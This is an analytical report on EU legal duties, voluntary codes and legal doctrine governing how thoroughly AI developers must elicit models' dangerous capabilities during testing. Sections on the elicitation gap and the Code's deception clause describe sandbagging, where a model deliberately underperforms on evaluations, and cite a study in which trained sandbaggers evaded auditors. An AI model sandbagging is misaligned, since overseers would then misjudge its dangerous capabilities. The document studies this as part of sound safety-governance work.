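# How well must AI developers elicit their models' capabilities? Legal duties, voluntary promises and outside judgements

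## What is elicitation, and why would a rule require it?

Elicitation is the work of bringing out an AI model's full ability through prompting, tools, extra computation, repeated attempts or further training. Developers and outside testers do this mainly when they check a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Most developers' policies on severe risks, and some laws, use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must adopt stronger safeguards. A model that stays below the threshold in testing can usually go on sale without them, so the safeguards a developer must adopt depend heavily on how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities.

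### From failing a test to lacking an ability

A developer that wants to release a model without the stronger safeguards typically argues that the model cannot do a set of dangerous tasks because it failed them in testing. This conclusion follows only if the testers worked hard enough for a capable model to have succeeded. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, count adequate elicitation among the core assumptions behind AI evaluations. They argue that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well, and that regulation should make developers state and defend them.

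A model that breaks into a test network once has shown that it can. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill, or it may have run out of time, had no way to run its own code, or refused the request. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that behavioural tests set a lower bound on a model's ability but give no upper bound unless the model cooperates. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly judges that, in practice, tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

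A developer usually needs to show only that the people who will have access to a model could not get it to do something. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* therefore treats the tester as a stand-in for a later adversary. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more labour and skill than all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model, so the team's failure is evidence that they would fail too. The comparison is much less reassuring if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a thief steals them. Attackers are then in nearly the same position as the testers, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out, and they have years to improve their methods.

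### The levers of elicitation

Changing the prompt takes the least effort of any elicitation method. Testers can word it so that the model plans ahead or splits a task into steps. They can also put the model in a scaffold, which is software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. The tools might include a command line, a programming environment or internet access.

Another way to elicit capability is to give a model more computation at test time. A model with a larger budget can reason for longer, notice mistakes and start again. Testers usually measure this budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. They can also use the computation for several independent attempts at the same task, and count the task as solved if any attempt works.

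The remaining methods change the model itself. Fine-tuning, or further training, can improve its performance on a particular kind of task. Testers can also use a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. An ordinary model that refuses a question about pathogens scores zero on it even if it could have answered correctly, and a user who later gets around the refusal will get the information that the test missed. Testers can use the same helpful-only model to examine many dangerous capabilities, whereas fine-tuning for a specific capability targets one kind of task.

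These choices have large effects. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. The effect of a larger token budget varies by test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI at both typical and much larger budgets. On FrontierMath, which consists of hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised the average score by about 12 percentage points. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, showed a similar gain between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, the larger budget added almost nothing.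 The gains also differed widely between models, so no standard correction works for low-budget scores.

Models do much better on hacking tasks when they have a larger token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes work with the security firm Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones, so a budget that was adequate for last year's model may be too small for this year's. AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the newest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14.

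### The elicitation gap and sandbagging

Under-elicitation is testing that leaves a model scoring below what it could reach with better elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between the reported score and the score that better elicitation would have produced. Small weaknesses in a test can add up to a large gap, as Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) illustrate with a calculation in *Frontier Lag*. If nine features of a test set-up each let a model show 95% of its performance, and the losses multiply, the model shows 0.95⁹, or about 63%, of what it could do. At 90% each, the figure falls to 39%. They acknowledge that real losses interact and can partly offset one another, so the numbers are only indicative.

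A reader cannot see the gap in the reported score. Measuring it requires someone to elicit the model better, and even then a still better method may exist. One partial check is whether the score is still rising when the testers stop adding computation. If it is, they have found only a lower bound. But a reader can apply that check only if the testers publish their settings, and many do not. Gringras and Salahshoor audited academic papers that evaluate language models and found that only about a fifth of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning mode was on.

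METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warns that testers may also overestimate a model if they wrongly dismiss real failures as easily fixable. Fine-tuning a model on the tested task may teach it a skill it did not have before. This hardly matters if the developer plans to release the model's weights, because an attacker could do the same training, but it may exaggerate the danger of a model that users can reach only through the developer's own service.

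All of this assumes that the model is trying to do well, but a model may deliberately underperform in a test, which is called sandbagging. That possibility weakens the case for trusting a low score, even when the testers have used every elicitation method. Redwood Research also lists less strategic reasons for a model to fall short. It may retain some aversion to harmful tasks after helpful-only training, or imitate how a human would approach a problem when another approach would suit the model better.

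Testers do not yet have a reliable way to detect sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably distinguish them from harmless models. A model that came to sandbag without being deliberately trained to do so might be easier or harder to catch. Even so, the result means that when testers see no sandbagging, this is weak evidence that none took place.

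### One model, two honest scores

A worked example shows how far a single choice can move a result. Suppose that a developer's policy sets a capability threshold at 50% on a set of hacking tasks, and that the model solves each task on 10% of independent attempts. With one attempt per task, its expected score is 10%. With ten attempts, the chance that every attempt at a given task fails is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

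1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

and the expected score is 65%. Researchers call this measure pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. The same model has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of 65%, and it passes the 50% mark at the seventh attempt. Two testers could each report their result truthfully and land on opposite sides of the threshold.

The arithmetic holds only if the attempts are independent and the tasks are equally hard. A model could also average 10% by always solving one task in ten and never solving the others, and its score would still be 10% after ten attempts at each task. A reader who sees only the pass@1 score cannot tell which kind of model it describes.

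The higher number is also not always the relevant one. Repeated attempts are most useful to someone who can easily tell which attempt worked. A hacker can run an exploit and see whether it works, while a person following a laboratory protocol may need weeks to find out. The experiments by McFadyen and colleagues partly support this. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit repeated answers added about 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, and about 9 points when they did not. On three of the other four benchmarks, however, this feedback made no significant difference to eventual success.

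AISI gives a similar example for token budgets, in which a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. A percentage threshold therefore means little without a fixed number of attempts and a fixed token budget.

### The developer's incentive problem

The company that built the model usually also runs the tests, pays for them and gains from a low score, because a high score can bring obligations. For instance, OpenAI's policy, excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Better elicitation takes staff time and computation, and the most likely result for the company is a higher score that brings it closer to such obligations.

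Even an honest team can under-elicit a model. If a release date is approaching, the team may use the first set-up that seems reasonable, record a low score and report it accurately. Commercial incentives partly offset this, because developers work hard to bring out skills that help sell their models, such as programming, and their safety testers can borrow those methods. But no product team has the same reason to bring out a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, which is where under-elicitation could do the most harm.

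Outside testers only partly solve the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the public is right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", and that developers who give outsiders access to non-public information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers depend on access that companies grant voluntarily and so "have to stay on their good side". According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers now get days with a model before release instead of weeks, often through a shared connection with usage caps. By comparison, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could complete the elicitation described in its early guidelines within a month.

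The main reason for a rule to require elicitation as well as testing is that a developer could otherwise comply by running a weak test. The weakest test is also the cheapest and the most likely to produce a result that suits the developer. Companies' own policies do not always address this problem. By METR's count in December 2025, nine of the twelve published policies set capability thresholds, while seven included a commitment on elicitation.

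### Four kinds of standard

The requirements come from four kinds of document, which differ in who writes them and in what happens to a developer that falls short.

The EU's AI Act places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess dangerous capabilities.

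The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in detail that the AI Act leaves open. Independent experts drafted it in a process run by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary and gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. The Code asks signatories for "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation".

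A company policy, or safety framework, sets out how a developer will test for severe risks and how it will respond to the results. The developer writes the policy and can revise it, so the company's main reason to follow it is to protect its reputation, unless a law such as California's requires the company to follow what it has published.

Technical guidelines on how to elicit capabilities come from METR, an independent evaluator; AISI, a government institute; and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents developers. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* advises developers, among other things, to separate the people who assess a model from those who build it and to allow for improvements in elicitation techniques after release. These guidelines have no legal force, but they can still matter to a regulator, who has to look at current technical practice to decide what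 a phrase like "state of the art" requires.

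## What does EU law require of a developer's elicitation?

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, but it does not mention elicitation. The Code of Practice supplies the detail, mostly in a few short clauses of an appendix on model evaluations.

### The duty in the AI Act

Article 55(1)(a) of the Act (reproduced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute as *Article 55*) requires developers to evaluate systemic-risk models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". These are general-purpose models whose developers have extra duties under the Act because of the models' high-impact capabilities. Developers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

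Annex XI lists what the technical documentation must contain. For a systemic-risk model, the developer must describe in detail its evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, it must also describe its adversarial testing and any adaptations of the model, such as fine-tuning. This paragraph describes the Act as adopted in 2024, before the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it in July 2026.

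Neither provision mentions elicitation. A developer could run a well-known hacking test with a small token budget on a model that refuses half the tasks, document both facts accurately and argue that it had followed a standardised protocol. The AI Office could reply that this set-up does not reflect the state of the art, but the Act does not define that phrase.

The Code fills the gap for developers that sign it. Nine independent experts wrote its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*), which bases its commitment to analyse risks on Article 55(1). Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers that do not sign can use other appropriate methods to comply. The Act's duties have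 applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later.

The drafters say they wrote these duties for about 5 to 15 developers, in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the final text. But the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years.

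### What the Code requires of elicitation

The Code's glossary defines model elicitation as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Propensities are tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive, and affordances include the tools and computing power available to the model. Elicitation aims to measure accurately the full range that "can likely be attained". The target is therefore higher than what a model does by default, but a developer need not anticipate every method that someone might later invent.

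Measure 3.2 requires signatories to conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" with methods that suit the model and the risk. Some of the testing must be open-ended, because a fixed set of tasks can miss unexpected behaviour. Appendix 3.1 also requires scientific rigour. The glossary's suggestions for showing rigour include repeating a test with prompts of different strength and reading individual attempts in detail, both of which can also reveal under-elicitation.

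Appendix 3.2, the central clause, requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during testing, such as sandbagging. The appendix mentions adapting test-time computation, rate limits, scaffolding and tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. These are only examples, so neither skipping fine-tuning nor trying everything on the list automatically determines whether a developer has complied with the Code.

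The wording on deception is demanding because testers cannot reliably detect sandbagging. A signatory therefore cannot promise that its model did not deliberately underperform, but it can show that it used the best available techniques to reduce that risk and allow for the remaining doubt when it interprets the score.

Appendix 3.2 also sets two minimum duties. First, the developer must match the elicitation abilities of the potential misusers in its risk scenarios. How capable those misusers are is a separate question, but the developer cannot choose them freely, because the Code requires it to write appropriate scenarios for each risk.

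Second, the developer must match the model's expected use, for instance by testing it with an equivalent scaffold and tools. Expected use includes the products the developer is planning or considering, as well as systems that already run on similar models, if the developer knows about them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. A company that sells only a chatbot would probably have to test its model as a coding agent if customers already use comparable models that way.

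Read literally, these duties set minimums. A developer worried only about unskilled attackers would still have to use state-of-the-art elicitation, because the appendix introduces the matching duties with the words "at least".

### Access, computation and time

Under Appendix 3.4, testers should have access, as appropriate, to the model's internal activity, raw outputs and written reasoning. They should also have the version with the fewest safety measures, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists".

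Because of the last three words, the clause does not require a developer to create a helpful-only version. A company without one can give its testers whichever version has the fewest safeguards. It would still have to deal with refusals, since Appendix 3.4 requires enough engineering support to find and fix refusals and software bugs that might artificially lower a score. If a model refuses often and the developer cannot get past the refusals any other way, it may in practice have to train a helpful-only version to satisfy Appendix 3.2.

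Testers must also have enough computation for long runs, parallel attempts and repeats. The Code gives no figure, which is probably sensible because AISI found that newer models make better use of extra tokens.

The Code is more specific about time. Testers need long enough to design or adapt a test, debug it, run it and analyse the results, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. This figure is an example rather than a rule, and a simple repeat of an old test could reasonably take less.

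The same standards apply to outside evaluators, whom Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to use in most cases. Access for only a few days before release would fall well short of the example. A developer can go without an outside evaluator if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty.

### The safety margin

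Even good elicitation may miss some of a model's capabilities, and Measure 4.1 requires developers to allow for this. Signatories define measurable "systemic risk tiers" based on the model's capabilities, much like the capability thresholds in company policies. When a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin for uncertainty. The Code's examples of this uncertainty include under-elicitation, improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment, and the chance that someone gets around the safeguards.

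The margin must be "appropriate", but the Code does not specify its size or how to calculate it. A developer with weaker elicitation should in principle need a wider margin, which gives it a reason to elicit well. But the developer estimates its own elicitation gap, and if it underestimates the gap, it will also set too narrow a margin.

### What the Model Report must contain

Before releasing a systemic-risk model, a signatory must prepare a Model Report, the safety report that it gives the AI Office. Measure 7.3 requires the report to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's risks. For each evaluation, the signatory must describe the tasks, the scoring and how it elicited the model's capabilities. It must also explain how the scores compare across model versions and test settings and, where applicable, with human performance.

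Some of the other contents also help a reader to judge the elicitation:

- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, with more if the AI Office asks for them;
- any individual attempts that materially affect how the developer understands the risk;
- the access and resources that internal and outside testers received;
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk from the fully elicited model.

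Under Measure 7.2, the developer must also justify why it considers the risks acceptable, give details of its safety margins and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model reaches the market. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The interim version must include the justification and the safety margins but can leave out the description of elicitation. The model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office learns how the developer elicited its capabilities.

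Under Measure 7.6, a developer must also update the report when there are reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include a larger computation budget for users, access to new tools and a material improvement in evaluation methods. A new scaffold that greatly raised hacking scores could therefore require the developer to reassess a model already on the market. Developers must generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

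Measure 10.1 requires the developer to keep certain records and hand them over on request. The developer must keep a detailed description of its evaluations for at least ten years after the model's release. It must also keep track of its key decisions and its reasons for relying on a particular method to meet the Code. If a team stops an evaluation at 10 million tokens, the AI Office could expect these records to show whether it stopped because the score had levelled off or because the budget had run out.

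The public may see much less, because Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must describe the results at a high level, but developers have no explicit duty to explain the elicitation behind them.

### Ways to a lighter duty

During development, Measure 1.2 allows "lighter-touch" evaluations that need not meet the full standard in Appendix 3. Developers run them at points they choose in advance, such as after a set amount of training. These tests can be automated and undemanding, whereas spending 20 business days on every intermediate version of a model would be impractical. But developers use the results to help decide whether to look more closely, so an under-elicited early test can delay a fuller one. The full assessment is due before the model goes on the market. Until then, the company's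 own staff may be using a model that has had only the lighter tests.

A model can also qualify as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk when compared with a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment. The developer must also know enough about the reference model and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model's foreseeable risk scenarios must not differ materially from the reference model's, and its scores on light benchmarks must be no higher, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. There must also be no known change to the new model's capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

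This status removes the need for outside evaluation and can also remove the need for six-monthly updates and a public summary. No clause explicitly waives Appendix 3.2, and the developer must run the comparison benchmarks under Measure 3.2, which refers back to that appendix. The scores used to claim the exemption therefore appear to need state-of-the-art elicitation too. Otherwise, a comparison run on a small token budget could make a newer model look no more capable than its reference model when it is actually more capable. The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for such errors but again gives no number.

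The chapter's first recital offers a further exception, stating that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" by less advanced means. This exception makes sense for a model that plainly lacks something the harm depends on. It is much harder to apply to an ordinary low score, which may only reflect weak elicitation. The word "conclusively" should prevent most developers from relying on weak tests. The recital guides the interpretation of the Code's measures and does not replace them.

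Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail in their Model Reports where their size and capacity make this necessary. The Code does not set a lower standard of elicitation for them.

### How the wording changed

The first draft of the Code of Practice appeared on 14 November 2024. It called for "best-in-class evaluation practices", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an entry in a database of digital regulation.

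The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, was much more concrete. Elicitation counted as state of the art if it matched the best combination of techniques known for the model or comparable ones, including methods the developer used internally. A developer with a better private scaffold therefore could not have met the standard by testing with a weaker public one.

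The second draft also proposed that, for the most severe risks, developers roughly match the elicitation effort of their leading non-safety research projects. A proposed performance indicator set the target for elicitation work at 75% of the engineering hours spent on the largest such project, and at 33% for lower levels of risk.

Hours are a crude measure, since they are a poor guide to skill and the company decides what counts as a project. But the comparison directly addressed the incentive problem, because it would have measured a company's safety testing against the effort it puts into its other research.

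The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) removed all the numerical indicators. Its chairs wrote that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and told readers not to expect indicators in the final version. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample company policy based mainly on the third draft, gives some idea of how a developer might have applied that draft. The imaginary developer promises to elicit the upper limit of "current and reasonably foreseeable capabilities". It bases its effort on the risk, the likely attackers and how close the model is to a risk tier. METR notes that the sample is not its view of an ideal policy.

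*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that outside assessment should be optional and that the Code should not require evaluation of whole AI systems. It also objected to the draft's prescribed qualifications for testers and its emphasis on access to a model's internals. The final Code kept outside assessment, with exceptions, and the duty to match expected use. It describes the testers' qualifications as "indicative" and requires access to internals only "as appropriate".

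The table compares the second draft with the final text.

| Subject | Second draft (December 2024) | Final Code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Best-known combination of techniques, whether internal or published | At least the state of the art, which the glossary places beyond best practice |
| Effort | Roughly equal to leading non-safety projects for the most severe risks | Adequate computation, staff and engineering support |
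| Deception by the model | Strive to use methods that minimise it | Use at least state-of-the-art techniques that minimise it |
| Expected use | Separate measures on AI systems and usage context | A minimum duty within the elicitation clause |
| Helpful-only version | An example of an elicitation method | Part of testers' access, if such a version exists |
| Time for testers | Enough to evaluate properly | Enough for each stage, with 20 business days as an example |
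| Safety margin | "Considerable" | "Appropriate" |

The final text is firmer on deception, expected use and time, but weaker on effort, where it no longer includes the only test that the AI Office could have applied by comparing two numbers.

### An invented hacking test

To see how the clauses work together, suppose a signatory is about to release a model for programmers, along with a coding agent that can search the web and work for hours. The company has set a risk tier at a score of 50% on 100 hacking tasks. Its testers allow one attempt per task, cap each attempt at 2 million tokens and use one basic scaffold with a command line. They test the release version, which refuses some hacking requests, rather than a helpful-only version.

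The model solves 30 of 100 tasks. Of the 70 failures, 12 are refusals and 25 are attempts that ran out of tokens. If the model could have solved all 37 under better conditions, its score would have been 67%, so the test cannot show whether the model is above or below the 50% tier.

Practical tasks are an accepted method under Measure 3.2, but the company would have to add some open-ended testing. The test falls short of Appendix 3.2 in several ways:

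- **Under-elicitation.** A token cap is not a breach in itself, since every test has to stop somewhere. Here, however, a quarter of the attempts were still running when they reached it. AISI's findings on hacking tasks suggest that a larger budget would have turned some of them into successes.
- **Deception.** The testers did nothing to detect or reduce sandbagging.
- **Misuse.** A criminal group could easily pay for more than 2 million tokens and try each task several times. The test would match only a very poorly equipped attacker.
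- **Expected use.** The coding agent has web access and runs for hours, while the test scaffold has neither feature. Using a single scaffold would have been acceptable if it had been equivalent to the product's.

If the company has a helpful-only version of the model and withheld it from its testers, it has probably failed to give them adequate access under Appendix 3.4. If it has no such version, it should have offered them the one with the fewest safeguards. In either case, the testers should have noticed the 12 refusals and tried to get past them.

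The safety margin must account for possible under-elicitation, so a margin of ten percentage points would be too small here. It would set the company's limit at 40%, and the model would pass with 30%, but the known faults could be lowering the score by as many as 37 points. A margin that wide would reduce the limit to 13%, which the model exceeds. The company would have to run a better test or treat the model as having reached the tier.

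The reporting duties are much easier to meet. The company could satisfy those parts of Measure 7.3 by accurately describing the token cap, the scaffold and the choice of version, and attaching five random samples. The samples might not reveal much, since there is about a 52% chance that none would be a refusal, although the chance that they would include neither a refusal nor an attempt that ran out of tokens is only about 9%. Under Measure 10.1, the company would also need to record why it chose its method. It could truthfully write that it used the same settings last year, but that would not make the elicitation state of the art.

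The lighter routes are of little use to the company at this stage. A score of 30% does not conclusively rule out the risk, and the company could claim the model is "similarly safe" only if a suitable reference model scored at least as high in a properly elicited comparison. If the company had run the same test halfway through training, as one of its lighter-touch checks, Appendix 3 would not have applied.

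## What do "state of the art" and "best efforts" commit a developer to?

Signatories of the Code of Practice must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to elicit a model's capabilities. "State of the art" appears in EU rules on medical devices, radio equipment and computer security, most of which leave it undefined. "Best efforts" comes mainly from commercial contracts, in which one party promises to try to achieve something for the other. No court has yet decided what either phrase requires of a company that tests an AI model, so applying them to elicitation means reasoning from older cases.

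### The German ladder

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) ranks "state of the art" against two other technical standards that a legislature can choose. In 1972, German authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a nearby farm sued to have it revoked. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a permit only if the operator took every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. A lower court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such reactors. The Constitutional Court disagreed and upheld the Act, comparing the three standards in its reasoning.

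The generally accepted rules of technology are the least demanding standard. To apply them, an agency or court only has to find out what most practitioners think, though majority opinion lags behind new technology. Schmitz, in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'*, adds that such a rule must have proved itself in practice but need not be the best available. German lawyers presume that published industrial standards qualify unless someone shows otherwise.

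The state of the art is a stricter standard because it can include a method before most practitioners have recognised it. This also makes it harder to apply, because an agency has to judge for itself how good a new method is and, as Schmitz points out, a court may have to enter a dispute among technicians.

The strictest standard is "the state of science and technology", which the Atomic Energy Act used. It covers the latest scientific knowledge, and Schmitz reads it as applying whether or not the resulting precaution is technically feasible and available.

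The judges accepted that all three phrases are vague and leave agencies and courts to decide what they require. They thought rigid rules would be worse, since a safety level fixed in a statute would hold back better safeguards. They also held that the acceptable probability of an accident falls as the possible harm becomes more serious. A recital in the Code similarly makes the degree of scrutiny proportionate to the risk. A developer should therefore expect closer scrutiny of its elicitation when it tests for biological weapons than when it tests for a less severe danger.

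### Cost and risk under the GDPR

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk. When choosing these measures, a company must consider the state of the art, the cost of implementation, the nature and purpose of its data processing, and the risk to the people concerned. Because the state of the art is only one factor, a company may sometimes use measures that fall short of it.

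Schmitz treats the state of the art as objective, so it does not depend on what a particular company can afford. Cost affects only whether the company had to reach that level. For example, a small clinic that cannot afford the most effective system for detecting intruders can argue that the price is out of proportion to the risk, but it cannot deny that the system is state of the art.

The GDPR does not define "state of the art", as the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, acknowledges in *What is "state of the art" in IT security?* ENISA helped publish English guidelines by TeleTrusT, a German IT security association. TeleTrusT defines the state of the art as the best performance of a security measure available on the market, according to slides on the website of LSZ (2025). Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, considers a general definition impossible and looks instead to existing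 standards and to examples that have succeeded in practice.

The BSI is more cautious than the Constitutional Court, which does not require practical confirmation. An agency has good reason to be cautious, because it can more easily prove that a company should have used a method if others already use it successfully.

Appendix 3.2 of the Code, which contains the duty on elicitation, does not mention cost. A developer that skipped an expensive technique would have to find a justification based on cost elsewhere, perhaps in the recital on proportionality or in Measure 3.2, which calls for methods appropriate to the model and the risk. Neither would help much, because the appendix makes the state of the art a minimum. As written, the Code is stricter about elicitation than the GDPR is about data security.

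### The Code's own definitions

Unlike the GDPR, the Code has a glossary, which Future of Life Institute reproduces in its online edition. The glossary defines best practice as the methods that developers of systemic-risk models accept, at a given time, as those that "best assess and mitigate systemic risks". The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". An appropriate measure is one suitable and necessary for its purpose, which may be best practice, the state of the art or something even more innovative.

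These definitions only partly match the German ladder. Best practice resembles the generally accepted rules of technology because both depend on agreement, but the German court looked for agreement among practitioners in general, while the Code counts only the companies it regulates. The Code's "state of the art" sounds stricter than the German one, because "the forefront of relevant research" could describe the latest scientific knowledge, which German law reserves for its highest standard.

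The definition of "appropriate" counts against that strict reading. It allows for innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art, and few methods could do so if every new research result were already part of it. The more natural reading is that a technique is state of the art once there is good evidence that it works and other developers could use it, even if few do.

Many duties in the Code require only appropriate measures, so best practice may satisfy them. Appendix 3.2 requires more than best practice for elicitation. A developer therefore cannot show compliance by proving that all its competitors test in the same way, since that establishes at most that it follows best practice.

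Taken literally, this would mean that if every developer adopted the best known technique, it would become best practice, and all of them would then need something newer to comply. That result can be avoided under the Code's recital on interpretation, which provides that each measure should be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A technique that nobody can improve on serves that aim however many companies use it.

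Under another recital, a developer's own approach should count as an advance in the state of the art if the developer can demonstrate equal or better safety outcomes by more efficient means. For elicitation, the obvious way to demonstrate this is to run the developer's method and the rival method on the same tasks and compare the scores. A developer that has never tried the rival method would struggle to show that its own is as good.

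### Who sets the standard, and how fast it moves

Only a small number of developers fall under the Safety and Security chapter, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page. If there were seven, four companies content with a cheap method could largely decide what counts as best practice. They would not need to collude, since each gains from a low score. Schmitz notes a similar problem in computer security, where industry associations want regulators to approve what their members already regard as best practice.

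The definition limits this a little, because it refers to what developers accept as best, which may differ from what they do. If a company's own researchers have published evidence that one method elicits much more capability than other methods, the company can hardly deny that it accepts that method as better. Evidence from outside the industry also counts towards the "state of the art", including academic research and the technical guidelines of independent testers.

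Under TeleTrusT's definition, a method that one developer keeps secret from its rivals is not state of the art for them, because it is not available on the market. A rule that counted secret methods would also be unfair, since no company could tell whether it was complying. Schmitz suggests that even a tool on sale might not count as available if its only vendor offered it to competitors on abusive terms.

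The AI Office may know more about the state of the art than the developers do, because it could learn from the Model Reports that most signatories use a method that none has published. It has to respect the confidentiality of those reports, but it could issue general guidance. The drafters asked it to regularly issue guidance on complying with the Code as the technology develops.

A developer probably has to use its own private method if that is its best tool, because Appendix 3.2 requires techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation, and a company that leaves its best tool unused has not minimised that risk. This duty is less clear because the final Code dropped the second draft's reference to internal techniques. A company could also argue that an objective standard does not become stricter for a company that owns a better tool. If the tool is part of a product, the separate duty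 to match the model's expected use would also apply.

The standard also changes over time. TeleTrusT, as quoted by Schmitz, describes a life cycle in which a security measure begins as scientific knowledge, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and becomes a generally accepted rule as it spreads. Eventually it loses recognition, and companies can no longer rely on it. Elicitation methods rarely reach a market in the ordinary sense. Teams usually copy them from a paper or shared code, so the nearest equivalent to reaching the market is a description detailed enough for others to follow. A method could go through most of this cycle within the lifetime of a single model.

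Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design, requires companies to consider the state of the art both when they plan their data processing and while they carry it out. The Code's duty to update a Model Report is narrower. For example, a new technique that would add only two points to a score far below the risk tier would not trigger it.

The Code has no grace period for methods that appear shortly before a release, but its example of 20 business days suggests that a team need not add a method it learned of a week before. The sensible course is to release on the basis of the completed tests, if the safety margin allows it, and try the new method soon afterwards.

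### Effort and result

A seller who promises to deliver 100 radios by Friday is in breach if only 90 arrive, however hard he tried, because he owes a duty of result. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, duties in English contracts are normally duties of result, and companies add phrases such as "reasonable endeavours" to soften them. Such a phrase turns the promise into a duty of effort, and a court then judges what the party did to achieve the result.

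The Code uses "best efforts" only in Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release. Developers must use best efforts to gather information for their estimates of when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. Nobody can guarantee that such information exists, so a duty of effort makes sense.

For elicitation, the Code requires signatories to "ensure" that evaluations meet at least the state of the art. This works as a duty of result for the techniques and a duty of effort for the findings. A team that used outdated methods would be in breach however hard it worked, but one that used the best methods known at the time would not be in breach merely because someone later elicited a capability it had missed.

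### Best efforts in English and New York courts

The Code does not define "best efforts". The most detailed case law on similar promises comes from English and American commercial disputes. These decisions do not bind the AI Office or the EU courts, but they show what judges expect from a party that has promised to try.

English contracts usually use the word "endeavours" rather than "efforts". In *Rhodia v Huntsman* (2007), which Pinsent Masons quotes, a High Court judge held that reasonable endeavours probably require a party to take only one reasonable course of action, while best endeavours probably require it to take all the reasonable courses it can.

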